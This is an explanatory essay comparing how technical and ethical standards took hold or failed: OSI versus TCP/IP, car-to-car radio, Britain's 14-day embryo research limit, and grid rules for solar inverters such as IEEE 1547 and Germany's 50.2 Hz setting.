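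In 1975 an international working group under Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, agreed on a datagram protocol and sent it to the CCITT, the standards body of the telephone authorities. The CCITT's telecommunications engineers rejected it as risky and untested, and the next year the CCITT published a virtual-circuit standard, X.25. Cerf resigned from the group and went to ARPA. He and Bob Kahn had already published the design that became TCP/IP, and they now developed it with a small group of ARPA contractors. Many of Cerf's former colleagues turned to ISO instead. British computer companies proposed the new ISO committee, with American and French support, and the word "open" in its name partly reflected a commercial aim of competing with IBM and the telephone monopolies.

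### Seven layers on paper

Charles Bachman, an American database expert, chaired the committee. Dozens of delegates from ten countries came to its first full meeting, from 28 February to 2 March 1978. They began with a "reference model" that split communication into seven layers. Each layer provides a service to the one above it and hides how it does so.

| Layer | Job |
|---|---|
| 7. Application | Services that people use, such as email and file transfer |
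| 6. Presentation | Agrees how the two machines will represent the information |
| 5. Session | Organises the conversation between them |
| 4. Transport | Moves data from one end to the other |
| 3. Network | Finds a route across one or more networks |
| 2. Data link | Catches errors between directly connected machines |
| 1. Physical | Sends raw bits down a wire or other channel |

Separate committees could then write protocols for different layers at the same time. Every protocol had to pass through four stages, from working draft to international standard. The members rarely agreed to drop an option, so regional workshops had to write "functional profiles", which picked from the options and filled in details such as the maximum length of a message. Manufacturers needed these profiles before they could build products with a fair chance of working with each other's.

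*Data Communications Strategy* (Mulvenna and Boland, 1996) reviewed the OSI standards process for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had promoted OSI for years. It found that a standard could take five years or more to go from proposal to approval, not counting the time needed for profiles. Nobody built implementations alongside the drafts, so the committees could not learn from trying out their designs. The resulting standards were very complicated and still left out things an implementer needed to know.

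The reference model, ISO 7498, appeared in 1983 or 1984 (Russell's article gives both dates). The CCITT, by then a partner in the project, issued the email standard X.400 in 1984 and a major revision in 1988. Standards for file transfer and user directories also came out in 1988, eleven years after the project began.

### The working-code rule

ARPA funded both the protocols and the first users of its network, and it wanted results quickly. Its contractors began writing early versions of TCP and IP in 1977 and tried them on the live network. The Defense Department published TCP and IP as standards in 1980. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the ARPANET's old protocol, and contractors had to be running TCP/IP to stay connected.

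The IETF, which took over maintaining the protocols after 1986, continued to write software and specifications together. David Clark, the MIT engineer who drew the two elephants, summed up this approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code". The IETF formally requires working implementations only when a specification moves up from Proposed Standard, but engineers usually brought code long before then. They also met for "bake-offs", where they connected their products and fixed what failed. Mulvenna and Boland call this a "reality check" that OSI lacked.

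They also saw weaknesses in it. Nobody kept a formal record of what the bake-offs had tested. Agreement was easier partly because most participants were North American, so there were fewer interests to satisfy. An early IETF meeting drew a handful of people, but by 1996 more than 700 people were attending.

OSI's supporters did plan to test products, but mainly for conformance to the text of the standard. Two products can each conform and still be unable to communicate. For example, McKenzie reports that many members of the session-layer group refused to name even one text encoding that every system must support, so two compliant computers might have no encoding in common. The equivalent internet protocol, Telnet, required every machine to be able to send plain ASCII text.

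### GOSIP, 1988 to 1995

The American government funded the internet protocols and then ordered its agencies to buy the rival OSI protocols. In February 1985 a committee of the National Research Council, a scientific adviser to the government, recommended that the Defense Department adopt OSI's transport protocol alongside TCP and eventually move to OSI alone. The committee had found few functional differences between the two transport protocols, according to *The Department of Defense OSI and TCP/IP*, a chapter of the online industry history History of Computer Communications. The case for OSI was that the rest of the world was expected to use it. The department accepted the recommendation.

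In August 1988 the Commerce Department issued the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile, or GOSIP. From 15 August 1990, agencies buying network products had to specify OSI protocols wherever these met their needs. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991), the second version, added remote terminals and some newer kinds of network. It also contained two large exceptions. An agency head could waive the rule if it would harm the agency's work or cost too much, and agencies could go on buying other protocols in addition to OSI "for the indefinite future". An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI products and still run its network on TCP/IP.

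In June 1988, 50 vendors, including IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, gathered in Baltimore for a trade show meant to put working OSI products on sale. An estimated 10,000 to 11,000 people came and saw mostly prototypes, according to History of Computer Communications' *Enterprise Network Event (OSI)*. The body responsible for OSI testing, which charged companies $200,000 a year for membership, had not finished its tests.

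In September, 54 vendors showed TCP/IP products at Interop, a smaller event with about 5,000 visitors. The organisers connected the exhibitors' equipment into one live network and gave joke tickets to products that broke the specifications. More than 100 TCP/IP products were already on the market by the end of 1986. A May 1988 survey, quoted in History of Computer Communications' *Interop (TCP/IP) Trade Show*, found that buyers in every sector planned to purchase TCP/IP within a year, with no sign that OSI was affecting their plans.

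In June 1992, nearly two years after GOSIP became compulsory, NIST's *TCP/IP or OSI* (1992) was still advising agencies that complete open systems were not yet available. In September 1993, NIST appointed a panel to reconsider the policy. *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (Bradner, 1994) explains that the use of other protocols, especially TCP/IP, had kept growing despite the rule. Bradner, who helped run the IETF, was delighted by the panel's draft report, which ranked the IETF's standards equally with those of the international bodies.

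Milo Medin of NASA, a member of the panel, told the IETF in March 1994 that the battle had ended long ago. The panel had received 81 comments. American organisations favoured its proposals by two to one, foreign ones opposed them by three to one, and most standards organisations objected strongly. Even the official notice of the final report, in the Federal Register (1994), asked readers to send questions by SMTP, the internet's mail protocol, although it gave an OSI address of more than fifty characters for fetching the report.

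NIST removed the requirement in May 1995, less than five years after it took effect, in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995). At the start of 1996, Mulvenna and Boland estimated that the internet had about 40,000 networks and 20 million users.

GOSIP failed to make the OSI standards binding through government purchasing, but ARPA's order of January 1983 was also a government mandate, and it worked. ARPA owned the network, the software existed, and anyone who ignored the order lost their connection. The Commerce Department had no such power over federal offices, and for most of GOSIP's existence it was ordering them to buy products that were scarce or unfinished.

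### Why OSI lost

Participants usually blame the committees first for OSI's failure. In *Untold Internet*, Landweber (2015) describes the standards as a hodgepodge produced by committees, and says nobody ever fully implemented some of them. Landweber was on the winning side, having built one of the first American networks to use TCP/IP, but former OSI supporters say much the same. In 1989, OSI advocate Brian Carpenter received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

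Slowness in writing the standards explains less of OSI's failure than it seems to. TCP/IP took nine years to get from Cerf and Kahn's paper to compulsory use on the ARPANET, while OSI had its reference model and an email standard after seven. OSI's damaging delay came later, between writing the standards and having products that anyone could install. ARPA's contractors had TCP/IP software to switch to in 1983, but OSI was still at the prototype stage when it was shown to visitors in Baltimore in 1988.

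OSI's complexity came from how much it included. Its datagram protocol did nearly the same job as the internet's IP, and one of its transport protocols corresponded closely to TCP. An engineer who chose only those parts would have had something much like the internet. But OSI also included virtual circuits, five classes of transport protocol and many further choices. Dave Crocker, a designer of internet email whose message McKenzie was answering, said that OSI's committees included what anybody wanted, while the internet's engineers included only what everybody wanted.

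Conflicting interests explain most of those options. Telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits and computer engineers wanted datagrams, so the committee included both. McKenzie remembers industry representatives who would hold up approval until their own company's protocols were in the standard. John Day, an American delegate, wrote that IBM's representatives stepped into other delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin". IBM had good reason to want a slow committee, since it had been selling its own network system since 1974. But Day's account is one participant's memory, published thirty years later, and Russell counts IBM among the companies that had invested heavily in OSI by the mid-1980s. Neither IBM nor anyone else got a standard written to suit it. OSI suffered from a stalemate among several groups, each strong enough to keep its own option in, rather than from capture by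 one of them.

Price also mattered. In 1981 DARPA paid to have TCP/IP added to Berkeley Unix, a version of the operating system popular in universities. Sun Microsystems was distributing the source code a year later. OSI's developers had to recover their costs through licences, and even the standards had to be bought and came only on paper. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that OSI was the more complete design but expensive, while TCP/IP was free and a customer only had to load it.

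Free OSI software arrived in the late 1980s with ISODE, a package that ran OSI applications over TCP/IP. Its main author, Marshall Rose, called OSI technology "ugly" in a 1990 textbook. Cost alone can't have decided the outcome, because TCP/IP already had a head start of several years by the time OSI was also free.

That head start is the remaining explanation, but its importance is easy to exaggerate. IBM's system and X.25 were both in service before TCP/IP, and IBM's had the company's customers behind it. Until 1992 the internet's managers did not allow commercial traffic on its government-funded backbone, so businesses had no internet to join. They bought TCP/IP to connect the machines in their own buildings. An early start helped TCP/IP because the software was cheap, ran on many makes of computer and was useful to an office even if no one else had installed it.

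On this evidence, the most direct cause of OSI's failure was that TCP/IP products existed when people began to need them and OSI products did not. The best explanation for why OSI products weren't ready is the quarrel between telephone companies and computer makers, which ARPA avoided by deciding the issue in the computers' favour before the work began. Landweber thinks OSI wasted billions of dollars outside the United States because governments there backed it and refused to fund internet research, but he doesn't show how he reached the figure.

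Russell objects to treating OSI simply as a warning against premature standards. The project trained a generation of network engineers, and he traces its collapse to the rule that any interested party could take part. His objection is fair, but open participation and early timing could both have contributed to the collapse. If customers had already been using networks in 1978, the committee could have kept what they used and dropped the rest.

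### What is left of OSI

Engineers still use OSI's layer numbers when they speak of a "layer 2 switch" or a "layer 7 attack", although the internet's own design has only four layers. Some OSI protocols lasted too, mostly where somebody adapted them to run with TCP/IP. When a browser checks that a website is genuine, it reads a certificate in the X.509 format, which comes from OSI's directory standard. Many companies keep their staff directories in systems that use LDAP, a simplified way to use the same standard. Large internet providers route traffic with IS-IS, another OSI protocol. Telephone companies adopted OSI's network-management tools, but its remote-terminal protocol was "dead on arrival", according to Mulvenna and Boland.

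The OSI committees planned ahead better than their rivals on address length. IP allowed about four billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that these would run out. OSI's addresses were much longer, and in July 1992 several internet leaders suggested solving the problem by taking over OSI's datagram protocol. Hundreds of engineers protested at an IETF meeting, and the leaders lost their positions. The IETF defined its own replacement, IPv6, in 1996, but it carried about 1% of internet traffic in 2013. TCP/IP had gained its users because it had working code, and having so many users then made its address limit very hard to change.

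### Car-to-car radio

OSI might have failed because of something specific to ISO, such as its national delegations or slow ballots. Car-to-car radio is a useful test of this, because a different body wrote the standard and the engineers had working equipment. Each car would broadcast its speed, direction and braking several times a second so that nearby cars could warn their drivers of a collision. Unlike cameras, radio works around corners and in fog.

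In 1998 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages the American airwaves, to consider what spectrum such systems would need. The next year the FCC reserved 75 megahertz in the 5.9 GHz band for dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a variant of Wi-Fi. The IEEE published the DSRC radio standard, 802.11p, in 2010. Test procedures for certifying products followed only in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Smart Cars and Trucks* (2021).

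By 2021 governments and companies had spent more than $2.2 billion on DSRC, with pilots in 27 states, and New York City had fitted it to 8,000 taxis, buses and refuse trucks. Yet according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Automakers to Blame for Potential Loss of V2X Spectrum*, the only car with the radio that Americans could buy was the Cadillac CTS of 2017 to 2019, and General Motors sold fewer than 50,000 of them. The FCC counted about 15,000 equipped vehicles.

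Both figures are tiny, and low adoption limits a safety radio more than most products because it can prevent a collision only if both cars have one. If 50,000 of the roughly 275 million vehicles on American roads carry one, both vehicles will have it in about one of every 30 million random encounters. The first buyer of TCP/IP could at least connect two machines in the same building, while the first buyer of a safety radio got almost nothing, and no carmaker could change that alone.

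A government could have changed it by requiring the radio in every new car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed this on 12 January 2017, eight days before a new president took office. The proposal received 492 comments. Most organisations that replied were in favour, while most private citizens worried about hacking, privacy or the effect of radio waves on their health. NHTSA took no further action for almost seven years.

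Meanwhile telephone and car companies developed a rival called cellular vehicle-to-everything, or C-V2X, which does the same job with mobile phone technology. The first version was ready in 2017. Wireless and cable companies were also asking for the unused spectrum. In November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and similar uses and kept 30 for vehicles, which would have to change to C-V2X. The Department of Transportation objected that 30 megahertz was too little for safety, and transport groups sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's decision in 2022. In November 2023 NHTSA withdrew its proposal in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), citing the new technology and the FCC's decision.

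Each party could blame another. The FCC reassigned the spectrum because carmakers had hardly used it in twenty years, and NHTSA dropped the mandate because the FCC had reassigned the spectrum. Mobility Engineering Technology blames the carmakers, who had praised the idea and installed almost nothing. They had enough time, but a company that installed the radio without its competitors would have paid for equipment that would rarely have been useful. In *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), the FCC also refused to compensate the states and cities that had bought DSRC equipment. It set their licences to cancel two years after the new rules appeared in the *Federal Register*, or around the end of 2026.

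The failure was therefore not peculiar to ISO. DSRC came from the IEEE, had equipment running on real roads and faced nothing like the quarrels of the OSI committees. Like OSI, it had official support, but no one felt compelled to adopt it. Its value to each buyer also depended on others buying it, and it then faced a rival with a larger industry behind it. Working code appears to be necessary for a standard of this kind, but it clearly isn't enough.

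### Where the successor stands in 2026

C-V2X has gone furthest in China, but there too the voluntary standard has spread slowly. In the first half of 2026, Chinese carmakers delivered 344,000 passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X, or 4.03% of the market, according to 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X*, a report in a Chinese business newspaper. Even if 4.03% of all cars on the road had the radio, both cars in an encounter would have it only about once in 600 times. The newspaper explains that the national standards were only recommendations, and that carmakers did not want to pay for a safety feature customers can't see when a larger screen would sell more cars.

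The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2021 that China had decided to make C-V2X mandatory, but the government was still drafting the rules five years later. In July 2026 the transport ministry published a draft that would require C-V2X radios in new buses, lorries and tractor units 25 months after the rule takes effect. An unnamed person in the industry told 范 that a working group with several dozen members had started work on a compulsory standard for vehicles more generally.

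Other countries have also turned towards the cellular technology. Volkswagen fitted the Wi-Fi type as standard on its Golf after the European Union shelved a plan to require it, but it is now among the German companies choosing C-V2X for later models. *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'* (정, 2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry is moving to a version based on 5G after years of slow progress with roadside systems. In July 2026 India's government gave notice that every new motor vehicle, including motorcycles and scooters, must carry C-V2X from 1 October 2028, which would make India the first country to require the radio in all new vehicles.

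## Embryo research: the 14-day limit

Every known laboratory kept to the 14-day limit on embryo research for three decades, but none could have broken it. Car-to-car radio was nearly the opposite case, since carmakers could have installed it and almost none did. The 14-day rule bars scientists from keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that forms at about day 14, just before the nervous system begins to form, and it is the first visible sign that the embryo is organising itself into a body.

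### Where the number came from

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. IVF also let researchers study embryos in a dish. In the United States, an ethics board advising the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare held eleven hearings on the subject and received more than 2,000 documents from the public. In 1979 it suggested allowing research up to the 14th day. The suggestion never became law, according to *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews and Gallego Marquez, 2019).

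The British government appointed its own committee in 1982 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Seven of the 16 members were doctors or scientists, none of them directly involved in IVF, and the others included solicitors, social workers and a theologian. The committee's report of July 1984, known as the Warnock report, made 64 recommendations. They included creating a licensing authority for IVF and embryo research, and making it a criminal offence to use a live human embryo in research after the 14th day.

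Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist on the committee, supplied most of the scientific argument. Until about day 14 an embryo can still split into identical twins, so she thought a definite individual did not yet exist. An embryo without a primitive streak also has no nerve cells and cannot feel pain. This second argument would have justified a slightly later limit. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days, when the earliest nervous system starts to develop, while the British Medical Association preferred 14. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, writes in *Background briefing 14 day rule Ethical considerations* that the committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquired moral status on a particular day.

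Warnock chose a number for a practical reason. If the law had named only a stage of development, a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that it was growing unusually slowly, and experts would have had to investigate each case. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock wrote in 2017, adding that everyone can also keep records. She accepted that the choice was partly arbitrary and that a slightly different number would have worked.

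Three members of the committee opposed all research on embryos. Four more would have allowed it on embryos left over from IVF, but not on embryos created for research. Britain's Chief Rabbi, Immanuel Jakobovits, complained that the committee had split the difference "at some random point". A few organisations, including a spina bifida charity, wanted a more flexible limit or none.

### Nine days at most

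According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021), nobody could keep a human embryo alive for longer than five or six days when the committee chose the 14-day limit. The paper concludes that the limit "imposed no tangible restriction" and that supporters of research lost little by agreeing to it, while opponents gave up their demand for a complete ban. Warnock similarly wrote that most embryos had lived three to five days in the laboratory, and that none had passed nine days before 2016.

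British scientists had something to gain from the limit, because Parliament came close to banning their work. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 to advance a bill from Enoch Powell that would have made all embryo research a crime. Peter Braude, an embryo researcher, helped organise scientists against it. In a talk reported in Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, he described sitting in the corridors of Parliament through the night, helping with amendments. The bill's opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time.

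The Medical Research Council and the obstetricians' college had meanwhile been preparing a voluntary scheme that followed the Warnock report's recommendations, including the 14-day limit. Their Voluntary Licensing Authority began in March 1985. Clinics and laboratories applied to it for licences, and its members normally visited them before deciding (AIM25, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, archive catalogue). The Medical Research Council paid for the authority out of its government grant, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1985). The council was also funding two embryo research programmes then, so it was helping to license work that it paid for.

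Matthews and Gallego Marquez report that scientists followed the scheme, and that several scholars think this helped to secure the eventual law. In a government consultation launched in December 1986, 70% of respondents favoured a statutory authority of the kind Warnock had proposed. In 1990 Parliament chose to permit embryo research within limits rather than ban it, and passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act. In an interview quoted by BioEdge, Warnock called the fixed number of days "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament". Braude gives more credit to luck. During the debates, doctors at a London hospital announced births from embryos they had tested for genetic disease, which gave MPs an example of what the research could achieve.

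Parliament tied the limit to a stage of development as well as a number of days. Under the provisions headed *Activities governed by the Act*, no licence can permit anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The next subsection treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, whatever the embryo looks like. The count starts on the day the process of creating the embryo began and excludes any time the embryo spends frozen.

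### Law in Britain, custom in the United States

Other countries took up the limit in different ways. Matthews and Gallego Marquez compared 21 of the biggest spenders on research as their rules stood in 2019:

| Rule | Countries |
|---|---|
| Government limit at 14 days, at the primitive streak, or both | Australia, Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom |
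| 14 days as a guideline only | China, France, India, Israel, United States |
| Limit of 7 days | Switzerland |
| No specific limit | Brazil |
| Research on embryos banned | Austria, Germany, Italy, Russia, Turkey |

The guideline group includes France and Israel, but by the paper's own description, neither France's law nor Israel's guidelines mentioned a 14-day limit. Scientists in both countries seemed to be following international practice. The countries with a ban had not adopted the limit either. Italy's law may have been partly a reaction against Britain's, which some Italians thought too permissive.

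In the United States, a scientist with private money may legally grow an embryo past 14 days. The federal government does not pay for research that destroys embryos, so the threat of losing a grant, which gave the NIH Guidelines of 1976 their force, does not apply. American researchers had only non-binding guidance from the National Academies and the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main professional body. The United States is therefore a better test than Britain of whether scientists would follow the rule by choice.

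### The experiments of 2016

In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, reported that they had kept human embryos developing for about two weeks without maternal tissue. Both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. Continuing would have been a crime for the British team. The American team could legally have continued but stopped to respect the international norm.

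This is evidence that the norm had some force of its own, but it comes from one laboratory. Matthews and colleagues wrote five years later that scientists everywhere still appeared to respect the limit, whatever their country's law. But a researcher who had gone further would have had a good reason not to publish. At first, researchers also gave up fairly little by stopping, because the new method had just let them watch several days of development that nobody had been able to see before. Warnock thought they should make full use of those days before asking for more.

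The issue of *Nature* that contained the American results also contained "Revisit the 14-day rule", an article by the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and two colleagues. Scientists had lived with the limit for 32 years with little complaint, and the campaign to change it began just as they became able to exceed it.

### The stem cell society drops the prohibition

The ISSCR's 2016 guidelines prohibited growing embryos past 14 days or past the formation of the primitive streak. In May 2021 the society lifted this prohibition without setting a new limit, citing better methods of growing embryos and the possibility that longer experiments would produce medically useful knowledge. It called for public discussion in each country and said specialist committees could consider individual proposals where the public and the law allowed it.

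David Albert Jones of the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic institute in Britain, said in the Centre's *Bioethicists Condemn Relaxation of 14-Day Embryo Experimentation Limit* that the only real limit left would be how long scientists could keep an embryo alive. This overstates the change for countries such as Britain, where the criminal law stayed the same. It is closer to the truth for the United States, where few other restrictions applied.

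The society represents the scientists whom the limit restrains, so it was partly deciding in its own members' favour when it relaxed the limit. Most members of the Warnock committee, by contrast, came from outside science and medicine. But the society made its reasons public and asked for wider consultation before anyone went ahead. The society could change its rule without asking a parliament, which the British regulator could not do.

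### Britain considers 28 days, then 30

In November 2024, the British regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), decided to recommend changing the law so that researchers could apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days. The authority's chief executive, Peter Thompson, described the period after day 14 as a "black box" in which scientists might learn how some pregnancies fail and some congenital diseases start. Progress Educational Trust (2024) reported that Thompson confirmed Parliament would also have to remove or change the reference to the primitive streak. Otherwise the law would still end each experiment at about two weeks, when the streak appears.

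In a briefing for a parliamentary debate in June 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics urged the government to modernise the Act. On the 14-day rule it offered evidence and options, and said it did not aim to advocate a particular outcome. On 8 December, the Council recommended a new maximum of 30 days. That would let researchers watch the neural tube close, which is the first step in forming the brain and spinal cord, and see the earliest organs develop. Anyone wanting to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a time limit for the particular project, and the HFEA would enforce it as a condition of the licence. The law would still set a maximum number of days, but many projects might never reach it.

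The council also drew on a public consultation, which Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes. Facilitators talked with 129 people in community groups, and about 100 others, chosen to be broadly representative of the population, met for six sessions in early 2026. Most of this second group wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, and they thought research must stop before an embryo can feel pain. The organisers did not ask anyone to vote on an option, so the consultation is good evidence that the public likes a fixed limit but weak evidence that it wants 30 days.

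Norah Fogarty of King's College London welcomed the proposal, arguing that scientists cannot study miscarriage and congenital conditions properly without seeing the stages at which they arise. Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, was unconvinced. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Smajdor said that the public hears of the promised benefits only from scientists, who have the most to gain, and recalled earlier promises about embryonic stem cells that now look exaggerated. Parliament has not yet changed the limit.

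### Clear, or merely free?

Smajdor wonders whether the limit was ever a moral constraint, or just a way to tell the public that some things were off limits, at a time when nobody could do them anyway. Warnock would have answered that the limit worked because it was fixed and left no room for argument. But she conceded that opponents could now argue, though not prove, that it had lasted only because nobody had the technique to break it.

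Smajdor's reading is stronger for the years before 2016, since scientific bodies gave up nothing by accepting the limit, which explains why they did so readily. The clear number still mattered then, but mostly to politicians. MPs who had backed a total ban in 1985 voted five years later for research with a limit, and it would have been harder to persuade them to accept one that depended on expert judgement.

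Since 2016 the limit has restricted research that might otherwise be possible. British researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, when they might be able to keep them alive. Their compliance is evidence against the idea that the rule held only while it did not restrict research. But pressure to change the limit began at once, as that idea would predict. The ISSCR dropped its prohibition five years after the experiments, and the HFEA asked for a change after eight. The limit's clarity made it easy to follow and check, but did not stop people from renegotiating it. In Britain it has stayed at 14 days because changing it takes an Act of Parliament.

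Warnock feared that changing the 14-day limit would take another independent inquiry as elaborate as her own. She reluctantly wanted to keep the limit for the time being, for reasons that had "nothing to do with science, and everything to do with politics". Reopening the question, she thought, might let opponents undo everything won since 1990. But the law was based on the assumption that embryos could not live for two weeks in a dish, and it has not changed in the ten years since that assumption failed in 2016.

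### Embryos that start from stem cells

The 14-day limit needs a first day to count from, and stem cell-based embryo models lack one. Since the Act passed, biologists have learned to make these structures, which resemble early embryos, from stem cells. No sperm fertilises an egg, and a model need not pass through the normal stages in order. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a model that imitates gastrulation, the stage when cells sort themselves into the layers that will form the body. In an embryo this is under way at around day 17, but a model could get there in less than 14 days without ever forming a primitive streak. It would comply with both parts of the rule while letting scientists study a stage that the rule prevents them from studying in embryos.

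Many scientists think that the limit should not apply to embryo models, since they can't develop into complete embryos. In Britain the models fall outside the existing regulations. In 2024 the research network Cambridge Reproduction and the Progress Educational Trust published a voluntary code of practice for work on them. The trust grew out of the campaign that Braude and his colleagues ran against Powell's bill, so people sympathetic to the research are writing the first rules for it, as the Medical Research Council did in 1985.

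The Nuffield Council supports the code as a first step but doubts that it will be enough if embryo models become more lifelike, especially if they might feel pain. It wants Parliament to state that the models are legally distinct from embryos, ban implanting them in a person or an animal for reproduction, and let regulators test forms of supervision on a small scale. Australia has instead in effect treated the models as embryos and applied the 14-day limit to them, and the council says that research on them there has almost stopped.

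## Rooftop solar: IEEE 1547 and the German 50.2 hertz rule

The 14-day limit at worst hinders researchers who want to go further, but obeying some outdated rules is dangerous. In the early 2000s, engineers in Germany and the United States required small generators to switch off under abnormal grid conditions, which was sensible while there were few of them. By 2011, Germany had so many solar panels following this rule that a disturbance on a sunny day could have switched off enough of them at once to cause a large blackout.

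### Why small generators had to switch off

Solar panels produce direct current, while the grid runs on alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. An inverter converts the direct current to alternating current. It measures the grid's voltage and timing, matches them, and feeds current into the grid.

The frequency also shows whether supply matches demand. When power stations generate more than customers use, their turbines speed up and the frequency rises, and when they generate less, it falls. Grid operators normally keep it within a few hundredths of a hertz of the target.

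A large change in voltage or frequency at a lone rooftop inverter usually meant that something had broken nearby. If a storm brings down a line and the utility disconnects the street, panels that keep running can keep the street's wires live, which engineers call islanding. A line worker who thinks the wires are dead may touch one. Automatic switches also try to reconnect a line within seconds of a fault, and if the street has drifted out of step with the grid by then, the jolt can damage equipment on both sides. Switching the inverter off quickly avoided both problems, and the grid lost only a few kilowatts.

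### What the 2003 standard required

The IEEE published its standard for connecting small generators, IEEE 1547, in 2003. Its limits left little room for waiting to see whether a disturbance would pass:

| Condition where the generator meets the grid | Time allowed before it must stop supplying power |
|---|---|
| Voltage below 50% of normal | 0.16 seconds |
| Voltage from 50% to 88% of normal | 2 seconds |
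| Voltage from 110% to 120% of normal | 1 second |
| Voltage of 120% of normal or more | 0.16 seconds |
| Frequency above 60.5 Hz | 0.16 seconds |
| Frequency below 59.3 Hz (generators of up to 30 kilowatts) | 0.16 seconds |

At 60 Hz, 0.16 seconds is about ten cycles. The generator also had to detect an island and shut down within two seconds after it formed.

The standard also prohibited small generators from actively regulating voltage, although inverters can do it well. Utilities already controlled voltage with their own equipment, and engineers worried that two controllers on one line would work against each other.

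Boemer, Huque and colleagues (2016) write in *Revising IEEE Std. 1547 and 1547.1 to Maintain Power System Reliability* that the committee assumed there would be few small generators. It wrote a standard for safety and power quality on distribution lines, the local wires that serve homes and businesses. It was not concerned with high-voltage transmission, where a sudden loss of generation matters most. Boemer, Huque and their colleagues worked at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund, and Boemer was a vice-chair of the later revision.

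### From voluntary standard to state rule

IEEE 1547 had no legal force of its own, but Congress brought it into federal law within two years. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added a provision to a 1978 law that lists policies for states to consider. The provision says that utilities should connect customers' generators on the basis of IEEE 1547 and its related standards, "as they may be amended from time to time". Each state's utility commission had two years to decide whether to adopt the provision and could refuse. *New Standards*, a guide for engineers from the chip maker Microchip, describes the Act as citing IEEE 1547 for consideration, and says that a state regulator or local utility must act to make the standard binding.

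Many did, and federal energy regulators also referred to the standard in their procedures for small generators. Manufacturers also had reason to comply because utilities and electrical inspectors generally expected inverters to be certified to UL 1741, a product-safety standard whose tests drew on IEEE 1547. The 2003 rules therefore reached nearly every rooftop system in the country, a far larger share of their intended users than GOSIP or car-to-car radio reached.

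The words "as they may be amended" were meant to keep the law current, but Boemer and colleagues point out that a new edition of the standard changed little until each state adopted it. Manufacturers also had to prove that their products met it.

### Germany's 9 gigawatts

Germany required small generators on low-voltage lines to disconnect as soon as the grid frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A frequency above 50 Hz means there is too much power, so switching off some generation is right. But every inverter had the same setting, so a surplus that pushed the frequency past 50.2 Hz on a sunny day would have shut them all down together and caused a severe shortage.

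According to the German economics ministry's (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services*, a study by the consultancy Ecofys found that about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity could shut down abruptly in this way, about the output of nine to thirteen large power stations. Europe's connected grid kept a reserve of 3 GW for sudden losses. The original surplus would have offset part of the loss, but the rest could still have far exceeded the reserve.

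The 9 GW figure is the installed capacity of the systems that needed altering, according to *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), the slides that presented the findings. The systems would produce that much only in strong sun across the whole country. At a third of full output, the loss would have been 3 GW, which the reserve could just cover, so the danger was limited to bright days. It was still real, because the grid's frequency could rise well above 50.2 Hz. At 10:10 pm on 4 November 2006, when no solar panels were generating, an overloaded line in northern Germany led the European grid to split into three parts, and the frequency in the north-eastern part rose to about 51.4 Hz.

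The slides listed three possible repairs. Engineers could update an inverter's software to follow either the rule that had applied to new systems since April 2011 or a similar one for medium-voltage lines. Under the 2011 rule, output falls by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, so at 50.7 Hz the same 9 GW would drop by 1.8 GW instead of switching off entirely. Engineers could also set simpler inverters to switch off at different frequencies depending on the model, so that they would drop out in stages. In the study's forecast, about a third of the systems, with some 4 GW of capacity, would get one of the software updates and the rest would get staggered settings.

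### Altering hundreds of thousands of inverters

According to the slides, about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kilowatts had been connected since September 2005. Smaller systems, mostly on family homes, were exempt. Someone would have to visit most sites, because operators could usually reach only systems well above 100 kilowatts remotely. At 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, the work would take about three years. The estimated cost was €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system, plus up to €2 million to adjust the standby generators that grid companies run during maintenance. This excluded grid companies' and manufacturers' administrative costs.

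In 2012 the government made the work compulsory with the System Stability Ordinance. Local grid companies had to arrange and pay for the changes, and owners had to cooperate. In August 2014 pv magazine reported that about half of the affected systems, by then estimated at 400,000, had been altered. Work on some 90,000 of them, rated between 30 and 100 kilowatts, was due to be finished that May but was not. Germany's Renewable Energies Agency blamed the number of parties involved, since each job could require a grid company, an owner, an installer and a manufacturer.

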